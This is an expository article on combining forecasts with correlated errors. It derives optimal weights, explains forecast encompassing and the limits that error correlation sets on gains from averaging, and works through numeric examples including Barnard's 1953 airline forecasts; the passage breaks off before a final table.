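# Combining forecasts with correlated errors: optimal weights, encompassing tests, and when combining gains nothing

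## Why models built on the same data make the same mistakes

Forecast combination merges two or more forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by taking a weighted average. Economists, weather forecasters and epidemiologists all use it. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace the idea back at least to the statistician Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weighing competition in 1906 and noticed that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the ox's weight. By their count, nearly 14% of the forecasting papers published in 2021 dealt with combining.

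Averaging usually helps less with two statistical models than with a crowd of strangers guessing the weight of an ox, because both models are fitted to the same historical data, often with similar techniques. Such models tend to be wrong at the same times and in the same direction, so a weighted average of them may be no better than the better model alone. Whether it is better depends almost entirely on how the two models' errors relate to each other.

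### Measuring the errors

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, as in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. A model's bias is the average of its errors, and its mean squared error (MSE) is the average of its squared errors. The square root of the MSE (RMSE) is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the outcome.

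Because mean squared error (MSE) squares each error, one large error raises it more than several small errors with the same total. In an example from The Economics Network, a site for economics teachers, two sets of forecasts each have errors that sum to −10. The MSE is 2.57 for the set with fairly even errors and 7.43 for the set that includes an error of −7.

Diebold and Lopez (1995) point out in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* that the MSE also equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the bias. If a model's errors average 3, a constant correction could therefore reduce its MSE by 9 without a second model. Some apparent gains from combining are only bias corrections of this kind.

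Throughout, model 1 is the better model (the one with the lower MSE), and e1 and e2 are the errors of models 1 and 2. The error ratio, k, is the RMSE of model 2 divided by that of model 1, so it is at least 1. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between e1 and e2. It is close to 1 when both models overshoot and undershoot together, and close to 0 when one model's error does not help predict the other's. Correlation measures movements around the average, so a bias that both models share does not show up in ρ and needs a separate check. All of these figures should come from held-out errors, meaning errors on data that nobody used to fit or tune the models, since a model's errors on its own fitting data are usually smaller than its errors on new data.

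A convex combination of forecasts is a weighted average whose weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The simple average, which weights every forecast equally, is the most familiar case. Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combination is the same weighted average of the individual errors. If models 1 and 2 have errors e1 and e2, and model 2 has weight w, the combined error is (1 − w)e1 + w·e2. The two error series are therefore enough to work out how any convex combination of the two forecasts would have performed.

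### When errors cancel

Suppose two models forecast monthly sales of some product, in thousands of units. The figures are invented.

| Month | Outcome | Model 1 forecast | e1 | Model 2 forecast | e2 | Error of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 97 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 110 | 112 | −2 | 112 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 120 | 119 | 1 | 119 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 130 | 133 | −3 | 134 | −4 | −3.5 |
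| 5 | 140 | 138 | 2 | 138 | 2 | 2 |
| **MSE** | | | **4.4** | | **6.8** | **5.5** |

Neither model is biased, since both columns of errors sum to zero. The RMSEs are about 2.1 and 2.6, so k is about 1.24. The error correlation is 0.99. The two models miss in the same direction every month, so their errors don't cancel when averaged, and the simple average is more accurate than model 2 but less accurate than model 1.

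If we replace model 2 with one that forecasts 97, 108, 119, 134 and 142, the new errors are 3, 2, 1, −4 and −2. These are the same sizes as before, with the sign flipped in months 2 and 5, so the model's MSE is still 6.8. But the correlation between the two models' errors drops to 0.40. Their errors now cancel in months 2 and 5, and the MSE of the simple average falls to 3.9, below that of model 1.

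A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. For any two forecasts,

The mean squared error (MSE) of the simple average of two models' forecasts equals the average of the two models' MSEs minus one quarter of the average squared gap between their forecasts.

The first term, 5.6 in both versions of the example, is the expected MSE from tossing a coin each month to choose a model. The second term is the amount by which disagreement between the models reduces that MSE, 0.1 in the first version and 1.7 in the second. Any disagreement gives the combined forecast a lower MSE than the coin toss, but it beats model 1, whose MSE is 4.4, only if the reduction exceeds 1.2.

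These two benchmarks are easy to confuse, and much of the enthusiasm for averaging is based on beating the easier one. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* uses the word "bracketing" for estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. If two judges ever bracket the truth, their average must outperform the average judge, even when accuracy is measured by absolute error. In the study's experiments, people commonly missed this and believed that the average of two estimates is only as accurate as the average judge. But the average judge's accuracy is what one would expect from choosing a judge by coin toss. Someone who knows which model is better gains from averaging only if the average beats that model.

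The simple average can also have a lower MSE than either model without bracketing. Suppose one model has errors of 1, 5, −1 and −5 and the other has errors of 5, 1, −5 and −1. The two models miss on the same side every time, and each has an MSE of 13, but their simple average has an MSE of 9 because averaging replaces misses of 1 and 5 with two misses of 3. The mean absolute error is 3 for both models and for the average, so this gain matters only to someone who minds large errors disproportionately. The simple average brings no gain when the models miss on the same side and by similar amounts.

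The correlation between the forecasts themselves can be calculated before any outcomes are known, but it is almost useless as a check for shared errors. In the sales example it is above 0.99 in both versions, because sales rise by 40 over the five months and any sensible model follows them up, while the error correlation is 0.99 in the first version and 0.40 in the second. Forecasts can also be uncorrelated when their errors are almost identical. For example, two forecasts of next month's return on a share might vary independently within a tenth of a per cent of zero, while the return itself moves by several per cent.

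### Where shared errors come from

In practice, different forecasters' errors are highly correlated. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, measured these correlations for real GDP forecasts from 1980 onwards in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly survey of economists. Only one of 1,229 pairs of forecasters had a negative error correlation. Few pairs were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1. Some pairs overlapped for only about 15 quarters, so the individual estimates are rough, but sampling noise could hardly produce a pattern this lopsided. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed the empirical literature and also concluded that offsetting errors, though ideal, are rare.

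Forecasts share errors partly because every outcome includes a shock nobody could have foreseen. Since the error is the outcome minus the forecast, the whole shock enters every forecaster's error. Elliott observes that forecasts therefore tend to lie closer to each other than to the outcome. The extreme case is a sudden break in the series, such as a financial crisis. Hendry and Clements (2002) note in *Pooling of Forecasts* that most forecasts fail in the same direction after such a break.

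Models also make the same mistakes when they share inputs. If two models both use a first estimate of last quarter's GDP that the statistical office later revises, the error in that estimate enters both forecasts. Leaving the same input out of both models also produces a shared error, because neither forecast accounts for what that input would have explained. Hendry and Clements analyse a more promising case for combining, in which each model omits the variables that the other includes.

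Finally, models can make the same mistakes because they use the same method. Two straight lines fitted to slightly different stretches of the same series will both miss the same bend. Armstrong describes a study by Lobo and Nair of quarterly earnings forecasts for 96 firms, in which averaging two forecasts by professional analysts reduced the percentage error by 0.6%, averaging two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and averaging one of each reduced it by 5.2%. These reductions are relative to the average error of the component forecasts, so they do not show that the mixed pairs beat the better forecast. They suggest that combining forecasts reduces error less when the forecasts are made in the same way.

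Each model's error can be written as a part common to both models plus a part of its own. Averaging the forecasts leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks only the rest. If the common part has a variance of 9, each model's own part has a variance of 1, and the parts are uncorrelated, then each model has an MSE of 10 and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.9. The simple average has an MSE of 9.5, which is a rather small gain for the work of running a second model.

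### Combining and encompassing: two literatures

Statisticians averaged estimates long before anyone had a theory of combining forecasts. *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) starts the modern history with Barnard, who in 1963 averaged two sets of airline forecasts and got a more accurate result than either. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), this example started the field. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) then allowed unequal weights and proposed choosing them from each forecast's past errors.

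Bates and Granger argued against the habit of picking the better forecast and discarding the other. They wrote that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information, either because it uses variables that the other leaves out or because it is based on a different assumption about how the same variables are related. They cautioned that the second kind of information does not necessarily produce a combination that improves on the better forecast. But this is the kind that matters for two models with the same information set, meaning what the forecaster knows when making the forecast.

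One of their own examples shows why the caution was justified. They forecast an index of gas, electricity and water output a year ahead, from 1950 to 1965, using two models fitted only to the index's past values, a straight-line trend and an exponential one. In a recalculation reported by Clements, the squared errors sum to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential. Combining them with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line lowers the total to 78.8. Almost all of this gain came from offsetting biases, because the exponential forecasts were too high on average and the straight-line forecasts too low. Adding the average of its past errors to each exponential forecast lowers the total to 77.0 without a second model. This correction used only information available at the time, whereas the weight of 0.16 was chosen in hindsight. When both models were corrected this way, every combination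 with positive weights did worse than the exponential alone.

During the 1970s a second group of researchers arrived at the same calculation because it was a convenient way to criticise models. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) describes how Nelson in 1972, and Cooper and Nelson in 1975, showed that combining certain econometric forecasts with a purely statistical extrapolation significantly reduced the error. The econometric models had evidently missed something in the past values of the series. In 1973 Granger and Newbold proposed a standard based on this idea. They thought that beating the extrapolation was too easy a test for a large model with many more inputs, and that the model's forecast should be one that adding the extrapolation could not improve. They called such a forecast conditionally efficient.

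Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, recast the idea as forecast encompassing and proposed a test that needs only the forecasts, so it could be used even when the owners of a large model would not or could not share its data. Model 1 encompasses model 2 when the optimal weight on model 2 is zero, where the optimal weights minimise the MSE of the combination subject to summing to one. This is a stronger condition than having the lower MSE. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* explains that encompassing makes one forecast redundant rather than only ranking the two, as accuracy statistics do.

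Someone combining forecasts sees a positive weight on model 2 as a chance to improve the forecast, while someone evaluating models sees it as evidence that model 1 has a defect and should be repaired. When Newbold and Granger published a large comparison of combining methods in 1974, several discussants objected that if a combination beat a time-series model, somebody had specified that model wrongly.

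In *Forecast combination and encompassing* (1989), Diebold defended combining on pragmatic grounds and tried to reconcile it with the work on encompassing. Diebold and Lopez later set out what is probably the most sensible version of this position. If forecasters could merge their information instantly and at no cost, they should build one good model instead of combining forecasts. They usually cannot do this before a deadline, so combining is the next best option. In the longer run, if neither model encompasses the other, that is a reason to improve both.

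This history leaves four practical questions for someone with two models and a record of their held-out errors. What weight should the weaker model get? How much would that weight reduce the MSE? How much of that reduction is lost because the weight is estimated from a limited number of past errors? Is there good evidence that the second model adds something the first one lacks?

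## The optimal weight and the gain it promises

The first two of these questions have exact answers if we know how accurate the two models are and how strongly their errors correlate. The formulas go back to *The Combination of Forecasts*, and they also show when the weaker model is of no use in a weighted average.

### Deriving the weight

With a weight of w on model 2, the combined error is (1 − w)e1 + w·e2. Let M1 and M2 stand for the two models' MSEs, and let C stand for the average product of their errors, meaning the average of e1·e2. Squaring the combined error and averaging over the record gives

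MSE of the combination = (1 − w)²·M1 + w²·M2 + 2w(1 − w)·C

A combination can gain because the weights are squared, so at w = 1/2 each model's own MSE counts for only a quarter. The last term offsets some of that gain when C is positive, meaning that the models tend to miss in the same direction. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university teaching notes, points out that combining can help even when C is positive, contrary to intuition, although a smaller C is better for given values of M1 and M2.

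The best weight is the one at which the derivative of this expression with respect to w is zero. The derivative is

−2(1 − w)·M1 + 2w·M2 + 2(1 − 2w)·C

Setting it to zero and collecting the terms in w leaves

w = (M1 − C) / (M1 + M2 − 2C)

The denominator is the average of (e1 − e2)². The outcome cancels in e1 − e2, leaving model 2's forecast minus model 1's, so the denominator is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. It is positive unless the forecasts are identical, and when it is positive, the solution is a minimum.

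Only relative accuracy matters here, so both parts of the fraction can be divided by M1. M2/M1 is k², and C/M1 is ρk if neither model is biased. The weight becomes

w = (1 − ρk) / (1 + k² − 2ρk)

Putting this weight back into the expression for the MSE gives the share of model 1's MSE that the combination saves:

share saved = (1 − ρk)² / (1 + k² − 2ρk)

The numerator of the first fraction, M1 − C, is the average product of model 1's error and the gap between the forecasts. It is positive when model 1 tends to be too low in periods when model 2's forecast is higher. For unbiased models, the share saved equals the squared correlation between model 1's error and that gap. Adding model 2 therefore helps to the extent that its disagreements with model 1 predict model 1's errors, and model 2's own accuracy matters only through its effect on this relationship.

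The versions with ρ and k hold only for unbiased models, because k includes any bias and ρ does not. The version with M1, M2 and C is exact with or without bias. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) assumes zero bias on the ground that a modeller can always correct it first.

In the second version of the sales example, where the errors partly cancelled, M1 is 4.4, M2 is 6.8 and C is 2.2. The optimal weight on model 2 is 2.2/6.8, or 0.32, which gives an MSE of about 3.7, compared with 3.9 for the simple average.

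### When the weaker model earns a positive weight

The denominator is positive, so w has the same sign as 1 − ρk. The weaker model gets a positive weight only if

k < 1/ρ

Machete states the same condition as a proposition that a weighted average improves on both models if and only if the error correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. Otherwise, a convex combination gains nothing. The MSE is an upward-opening parabola in w. If its lowest point lies at or below w = 0, the MSE rises from w = 0 to w = 1, so any positive weight on model 2 increases the error.

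The product ρk is also the slope of a line fitted to model 2's errors against model 1's, so it measures how far model 2 misses, on average, for each unit by which model 1 misses. If the slope is below one, model 2 tends to miss by less when model 1 misses badly, so giving model 2 a small weight helps. If it is above one, model 2 tends to miss in the same direction by more. The slope is exactly one when model 2's forecast is model 1's forecast plus unrelated noise. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give this as a case where it is best to ignore the noisier forecast.

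The condition becomes stricter as the correlation rises. At ρ = 0.5, the weaker model gets a positive weight as long as its RMSE is less than twice that of the better model. At ρ = 0.95, its RMSE must be less than 5.3% higher. If the errors are uncorrelated, there is no limit, although a model with ten times the RMSE would get a weight of only about 1% and reduce the MSE by about 1%.

For a given positive ρ, a convex combination of two forecasts improves on the better model's MSE by the largest share, (1 − ρ)/2, when the two models are equally accurate. This upper limit can be computed from the error correlation alone. At ρ = 0.9, no convex combination can improve on the better model's MSE by more than 5%, or on its RMSE by more than about 2.5%.

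### The airline forecasts of 1953

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* reprints the errors of the two forecasts that Barnard averaged, which predicted the airline passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. One came from a Box-Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. The other came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values, giving the most weight to recent ones. The Box-Jenkins model has the lower MSE, so it is model 1.

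| Month | e1 (Box-Jenkins) | e2 (exponential smoothing) | Error of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| February | −10 | 6 | −2 |
| March | 24 | 18 | 21 |
| April | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| May | −9 | 3 | −3 |
| June | −22 | −17 | −19.5 |
| July | 10 | −24 | −7 |
| August | 2 | −16 | −7 |
| September | −11 | −12 | −11.5 |
| October | −10 | −9 | −9.5 |
| November | −12 | −12 | −12 |
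| December | −7 | −13 | −10 |
| **MSE** | **188** | **196** | **150** |

The average product of the errors is 108.1, and the unrounded MSEs are 187.7 and 196.1. The optimal weight on exponential smoothing is therefore 79.6/167.6, or 0.47, which lowers the MSE by 20%, to 149.9. Here k is 1.02, and ρ is about 0.56 with the small biases left in, or 0.55 without them. At that correlation, the RMSE of exponential smoothing could have been more than 70% above the other forecast's before its optimal weight fell to zero. The errors have opposite signs in five of the twelve months, and July contributes most to the gain.

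The simple average has an MSE of 150.0, only 0.1 more than the optimal weight gives. The gain is small partly because the optimal weight, 0.47, is close to one half, and partly because the MSE changes slowly around its minimum. A weight that is off by d raises the MSE by d² times the average squared gap between the forecasts, which is 167.6 here. A weight that is off by 0.1 therefore adds only 1.7 to the MSE.

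Unlike the gain in the gas, electricity and water example, this gain does not come from offsetting biases. Both models forecast slightly too high on average, Box-Jenkins by 2.2 and exponential smoothing by 4.75. Removing these biases in hindsight lowers their MSEs to 183.0 and 173.5 respectively, which makes exponential smoothing the better model. The optimal combination then has an MSE of 137.9, again about 20% below that of exponential smoothing.

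The errors are also correlated from month to month, and a forecaster can exploit this without a second model. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* finds a correlation of about 0.54 between the combined error in one month and in the next. Adding half of last month's combined error to this month's forecast lowers the MSE from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than combining gave. The same correction also works on exponential smoothing alone, which forecast too high in each of the last seven months. For these airline forecasts, corrected exponential smoothing has an MSE of 100 from February to December, compared with 112 for the corrected combination. Twelve months are too few to prefer one method over the other.

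### Two models with an error correlation of 0.95

An error correlation of 0.56 is low for two models built on the same data. In the next table, ρ is 0.95 and the error ratio varies. The savings are shares of the better model's MSE, and a minus sign in the last two columns means the combination is worse than the better model.

| k | Optimal w | Saving at optimal w | Saving of best convex combination | Saving of simple average |
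|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1.05 | 0.02 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | −2.4% |
| 1.10 | −0.38 | 1.7% | 0 | −7.5% |
| 1.20 | −0.88 | 12.3% | 0 | −18.0% |

Combining two equally accurate models saves 2.5%. A 2% difference in RMSE removes more than half of that saving, and a 5% difference removes practically all of it. Above k = 1.053, the optimal weight on the worse model is negative, so the best convex combination is the better model alone. The saving in the third column starts to grow again beyond that point.

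The simple average fails much earlier than the optimal weight. Its MSE is (1 + k² + 2ρk)/4 times that of model 1. It beats model 1 when this multiple is below one, or when k² + 2ρk − 3 is negative. Solving the quadratic gives

k < √(ρ² + 3) − ρ

At ρ = 0.95 the limit is 1.026. An equivalent and perhaps handier condition is that the simple average beats the better model exactly when the optimal weight on the weaker model is above one quarter. This is because the MSE is a symmetric parabola around the optimal weight, and an optimum above one quarter is closer to one half than to zero.

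| ρ | Largest k with a positive weight | Largest k at which the simple average wins | Largest convex saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 1.053 | 1.026 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 1.010 | 1.005 | 0.5% |

When errors are highly correlated, the simple average stops beating the better model at about half the RMSE gap at which the optimal weight on the weaker model falls to zero. Someone who averages two similar models without checking their accuracy is therefore relying on them to be almost equally good. At ρ = 0.95, averaging lowers MSE by at most 2.5%, but if the weaker model's RMSE is 10% higher, the average's MSE is 7.5% higher than the better model's.

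### What negative weights do

A weight of −0.38 on model 2 means a weight of 1.38 on model 1, because the two sum to one. If model 1 forecasts 100 and model 2 forecasts 104, the combined forecast is about 98.5, which is lower than both.

A negative weight on model 2 makes sense when it makes the same errors as model 1, only larger. If model 2's forecast is above model 1's, both are probably too high, and model 2's is further off. The gap between them then shows the direction of model 1's error and gives some indication of its size. Radchenko and colleagues regard this joint over- or underestimation as the usual situation in which negative weights arise.

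In the extreme case, the errors correlate perfectly and model 2's error is always k times model 1's. The optimal weight on model 2 is then −1/(k − 1), and the combined error is zero. If k is 1.10, the weights are 11 on model 1 and −10 on model 2. When the outcome is 100 and model 1 forecasts 98, model 2 forecasts 97.8, and the combined forecast is 11 × 98 − 10 × 97.8 = 100.

The usual claim that combining forecasts with highly correlated errors gains nothing is therefore true only of convex combinations. In the following table, k is fixed at 1.10 and the correlation rises.

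| ρ | Optimal w | Saving at optimal w | Saving of best convex combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 0.95 | −0.38 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 0.99 | −2.78 | 25% | 0 |
| 1.00 | −10 | 100% | 0 |

The saving falls to zero at ρ = 1/k, about 0.91, and then climbs to 100% as ρ approaches 1. The gains above 1/k require negative weights. Radchenko and colleagues note that neither empirical work nor simulations confirm these theoretical gains, because forecasters have to estimate the weights. Most forecasters avoid the problem by setting negative weights to zero.

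The first version of the sales example shows why they are cautious. The average product of the errors is 5.4, which is more than model 1's MSE of 4.4. The optimal weight on model 2 is therefore negative, at −2.5, and the MSE at that weight is 1.9, which is 57% lower than model 1's. But the two models' forecasts differ in only two of the five months, by one unit each time. That is too little evidence to justify multiplying next month's gap by −2.5.

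### Why the weight is unstable when the models are alike

If two unbiased models are equally accurate, the optimal weight is one half at any correlation below one. But the weight becomes more sensitive to small differences in accuracy as the correlation rises. When the error ratio k is near 1, a rise of 0.01 in k lowers the weight by about 0.01/(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.01 at ρ = 0.5, 0.1 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.5 at ρ = 0.99.

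Suppose ρ is 0.99 and the two models are equally good. If model 2's RMSE is 2% above model 1's in a sample by chance, the formula gives model 2 a weight of −0.47. If model 1's RMSE is 2% higher instead, model 2's weight is 1.47. Small changes in the correlation matter too. With k fixed at 1.05, the weight falls from 0.10 at ρ = 0.94 to −0.09 at ρ = 0.96. Radchenko and colleagues show that when the errors are perfectly correlated, the weight jumps between large positive and large negative values as the ranking of the two models changes. If the forecasts are identical, the formula is zero divided by zero, and every weight does equally well.

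Extreme weights raise the MSE less than their size suggests, because the forecasts barely differ when their errors are this similar. At ρ = 0.99 and k = 1, the average squared gap between the forecasts is 2% of either model's MSE, so a weight that is off by one raises the MSE by 2% of a single model's MSE. That is still four times the largest possible reduction from combining, which is only 0.5%. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* identifies instability in the weights as an important reason why weights that account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice.

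Real forecasters are often in this position. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, compared pairs of forecasters in the US SPF who had predicted real GDP in at least 40 of the same quarters. Most pairs had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors, even after an adjustment meant to remove shocks that nobody could have foreseen.

### More than two forecasts

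With n forecasts, the averages of the squared errors and of their products fill a square table, or matrix, usually written Σ. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the errors of forecasts i and j, so the MSEs lie on the diagonal. If ι is a column of ones, the optimal weights are

w = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι)

and the MSE at those weights is 1/(ι′Σ⁻¹ι). In practice this means finding n numbers that give one when multiplied into each row of Σ and summed, and then dividing each number by their total. At the solution, every forecast's error has the same average product with the combined error. If one forecast had a lower average product than the others, shifting some weight to it would reduce the MSE. In the airline example, this average product is 149.9 for both models, which is also the MSE of the combination.

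The simple average is optimal exactly when every row of Σ has the same sum. For two forecasts, this requires equal MSEs. For four, the row sums can be equal even when the correlations differ, as in Elliott and Liao's examples, where all four MSEs are equal. One example has two pairs of highly correlated forecasts, with the same correlation within each pair and a lower one between the pairs.

With more than two forecasts, checking them in pairs is not enough to find the optimal weights. For example, suppose three forecasts each have an MSE of 1. The first has an error correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, whose errors are uncorrelated with each other. Any two of them combined alone would get equal weights, yet the optimal weights for all three are −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Averaging only the second and third gives an MSE of 0.50, and including the first in the simple average raises it to 0.60.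 The first forecast is as accurate as the others, but its error largely repeats theirs. Radchenko and colleagues derive the general condition for a negative weight and find that many moderate correlations with other forecasts can produce one.

The calculation is much simpler if every forecast has the same MSE, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation. The MSE of the simple average contains n squared errors and n(n − 1) products, all divided by n², which works out as

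MSE of the simple average = σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the MSE approaches a floor of ρσ². In the earlier example, where the common error variance of 9 is the floor, using ten forecasts instead of two would lower the MSE only from 9.5 to 9.1.

The same result can be expressed as an effective number of independent forecasts. Averaging m uncorrelated forecasts gives an MSE of σ²/m, so n correlated forecasts are worth

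effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) introduced this way of counting in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. According to Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, the derivation compares a decision maker who consults correlated experts with one who consults independent experts, and solves for the number of independent experts that gives the same error variance. This effective number stays below 1/ρ, however many forecasts are combined.

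| ρ | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low". *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9, and finds that they reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random noise still averages out, falling to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel's verdicts are much more consistent than a single evaluator's but not much less biased.

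Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured how the MSE falls as the number of forecasters in an average grows. They repeatedly drew random groups of each size from US SPF forecasts for one to four quarters ahead, covering late 1968 to mid-2023. Their estimates of ρ are 0.80 to 0.84 for output growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. One quarter ahead, averaging five forecasters lowers the MSE by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation, and averaging fifteen lowers it by 18% and 39%. Groups of five to ten forecasters achieve most of the gain.

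These reductions are relative to a forecaster drawn at random, not to the best one. The formula's almost perfect fit to the survey is no evidence that all pairs of forecasters have equally correlated errors. Diebold and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the average MSE over all groups of a given size follows this formula for any set of unbiased forecasts. In this general case, σ² is the forecasters' average MSE, and ρ is the average product of two forecasters' errors divided by σ².

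If the correlations are equal but the MSEs are not, the simple average is no longer optimal, and a larger pool makes it harder for a forecast to get a positive weight. Its weight is positive only if its RMSE is less than (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(nρ) times the harmonic mean of all the RMSEs (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). With two forecasts, this condition reduces to k < 1/ρ. With ten forecasts and error correlations of 0.95, the multiple is 1.005, so a forecast whose RMSE is 1% above the harmonic mean gets a negative weight.

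## Which kinds of shared information remove the gain

Two forecasts can have an error correlation of 0.9 because one model is redundant or because the target is very hard to predict. A redundant model uses only part of the better model's information, so no weighted average of the two will beat the better model. When the target is hard to predict, a large shock enters both forecast errors, but each model also makes separate errors that can partly cancel when the forecasts are averaged.

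### When the better model already uses everything

Model 1 uses its information set fully if its forecast is the conditional expectation of the outcome, meaning the average outcome across all occasions on which that information is the same. Suppose this holds and model 2's forecast depends only on information in the same set. The gap g is model 2's forecast minus model 1's, and G is the average of g².

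Take all the occasions on which the information is the same. Model 1's errors average zero across them, because the forecast is their average outcome. The gap is the same number on all of them, since both forecasts follow from the information. The product e1·g therefore averages zero across these occasions, and so it averages zero overall. The combined forecast is model 1's forecast plus w·g, which makes the combined error e1 − w·g, and

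MSE of the combination = M1 − 2w·(average of e1·g) + w²·G = M1 + w²·G

Here C equals M1, so the numerator of the weight formula is zero and the optimal weight on model 2 is zero. Any other weight, positive or negative, raises the MSE, and the simple average raises it by G/4. If model 2 is also unbiased, ρk = C/M1 = 1, so ρ = 1/k.

Hendry and Clements start from a stronger version of this result. In a stable world, no other forecast based on the same information, whether a weighted average or not, has a lower MSE than the conditional expectation. Since combining often helps in practice, they conclude that real forecasts must fall short of the conditional expectation.

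Suppose a shop's monthly sales are 100 + A + B plus a shock. A is 4 or −4, B is 2 or −2, and the shock is 3 or −3, each with equal probability and independently of the others. Model 1 forecasts 100 + A + B, and Model 2 forecasts 100 + A. Both forecasts include A, so their errors depend only on B and the shock, which gives four equally likely cases.

| B | Shock | e1 | e2 | Error of simple average |
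|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| −2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 | −3 | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| **MSE** | | **9** | **13** | **10** |

Here k is 1.20 and ρ is 0.83, which is 1/k. Model 2 comes closer to the outcome in half the cases, but a forecaster can't identify those cases in advance, because model 1's next error is as likely to be 3 as −3 whether B is 2 or −2. This pair gains nothing from combining, although two equally accurate models would gain 2.5% even with an error correlation of 0.95.

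### When the better model is misspecified

If model 1 is misspecified, its errors no longer average zero given the information, and the proof fails at its first step. Whether model 2 then earns a positive weight depends on how the gap relates to what model 1 gets wrong. The sales example can illustrate several possibilities.

| Mistake | M1 | M2 | Optimal w | MSE at optimal w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
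| None | 9 | 13 | 0 | 9 |
| Model 1 adds 1.5B instead of B | 10 | 13 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Model 1 adds 0.5B instead of B | 10 | 13 | −1 | 9 |
| Both models add 0.5A instead of A | 13 | 17 | 0 | 13 |

A convex combination helps only when model 1 overreacts to B. Model 2 does not react to B, so giving it a weight of one third brings the combined response back to exactly B. If model 1 underreacts, model 2 needs a negative weight. In the last row, both models have the same error involving A. Correcting it would cut model 1's MSE from 13 to 9, but combining the models cannot correct it, because the difference between the two forecasts depends only on B. An optimal weight of zero on model 2 therefore does not show that model 1 is a good model.

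These differences may not show up in errors from the fitting period, which is another reason to use held-out errors. Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear model, leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input over that period. If model 2 is a linear model fitted to the same data using only some of model 1's inputs, its optimal weight over the fitting period is therefore zero, however badly model 1 overfits.

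### Shocks that nobody could have foreseen

In *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, Elliott (2011) splits each forecast error into a shock and the forecaster's own error. The shock is the outcome minus its conditional expectation given all the forecasters' combined information. The forecaster's own error is that conditional expectation minus the forecast. The shock is the same for every forecaster and uncorrelated with their own errors, so a shock with variance s adds s to every MSE and to the average product of any two forecasters' errors.

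In the two-model formula, w = (M1 − C)/(M1 + M2 − 2C), s cancels from both the numerator and the denominator. With more forecasts, s still doesn't affect the optimal weights, because when the weights sum to one, the whole shock enters the combined error and adds s to the MSE of every combination. The difference in MSE between any two combinations therefore stays the same, but it becomes a smaller share of the total.

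Suppose the two models' own errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 2.

| Shock variance | ρ | k | Optimal w | MSE saved | Share of M1 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| 99 | 0.985 | 1.005 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.3% |

As the shared shock grows, the error correlation ρ rises towards 1, but the error ratio falls towards 1 fast enough to stay below 1/ρ. In the special case where one model uses its information fully, it has no error beyond the shock, so the other model's error has nothing to offset.

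Elliott's simulation combines three forecasts whose own errors have variances of 1, 5 and 5 and covariances of 0.2. The optimal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which are far from equal. Elliott generates 10,000 samples of 80 periods each, estimates the weights on the first 40 periods, and updates them before each later forecast. The average estimated weights barely change with the size of the shock. The first stays at 0.751 and the second stays between 0.126 and 0.129.

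In the next table, the relative loss is the percentage by which the simple average's MSE exceeds the weighted combination's. The figures for known weights follow from Elliott's formula, and the last two columns are simulation results.

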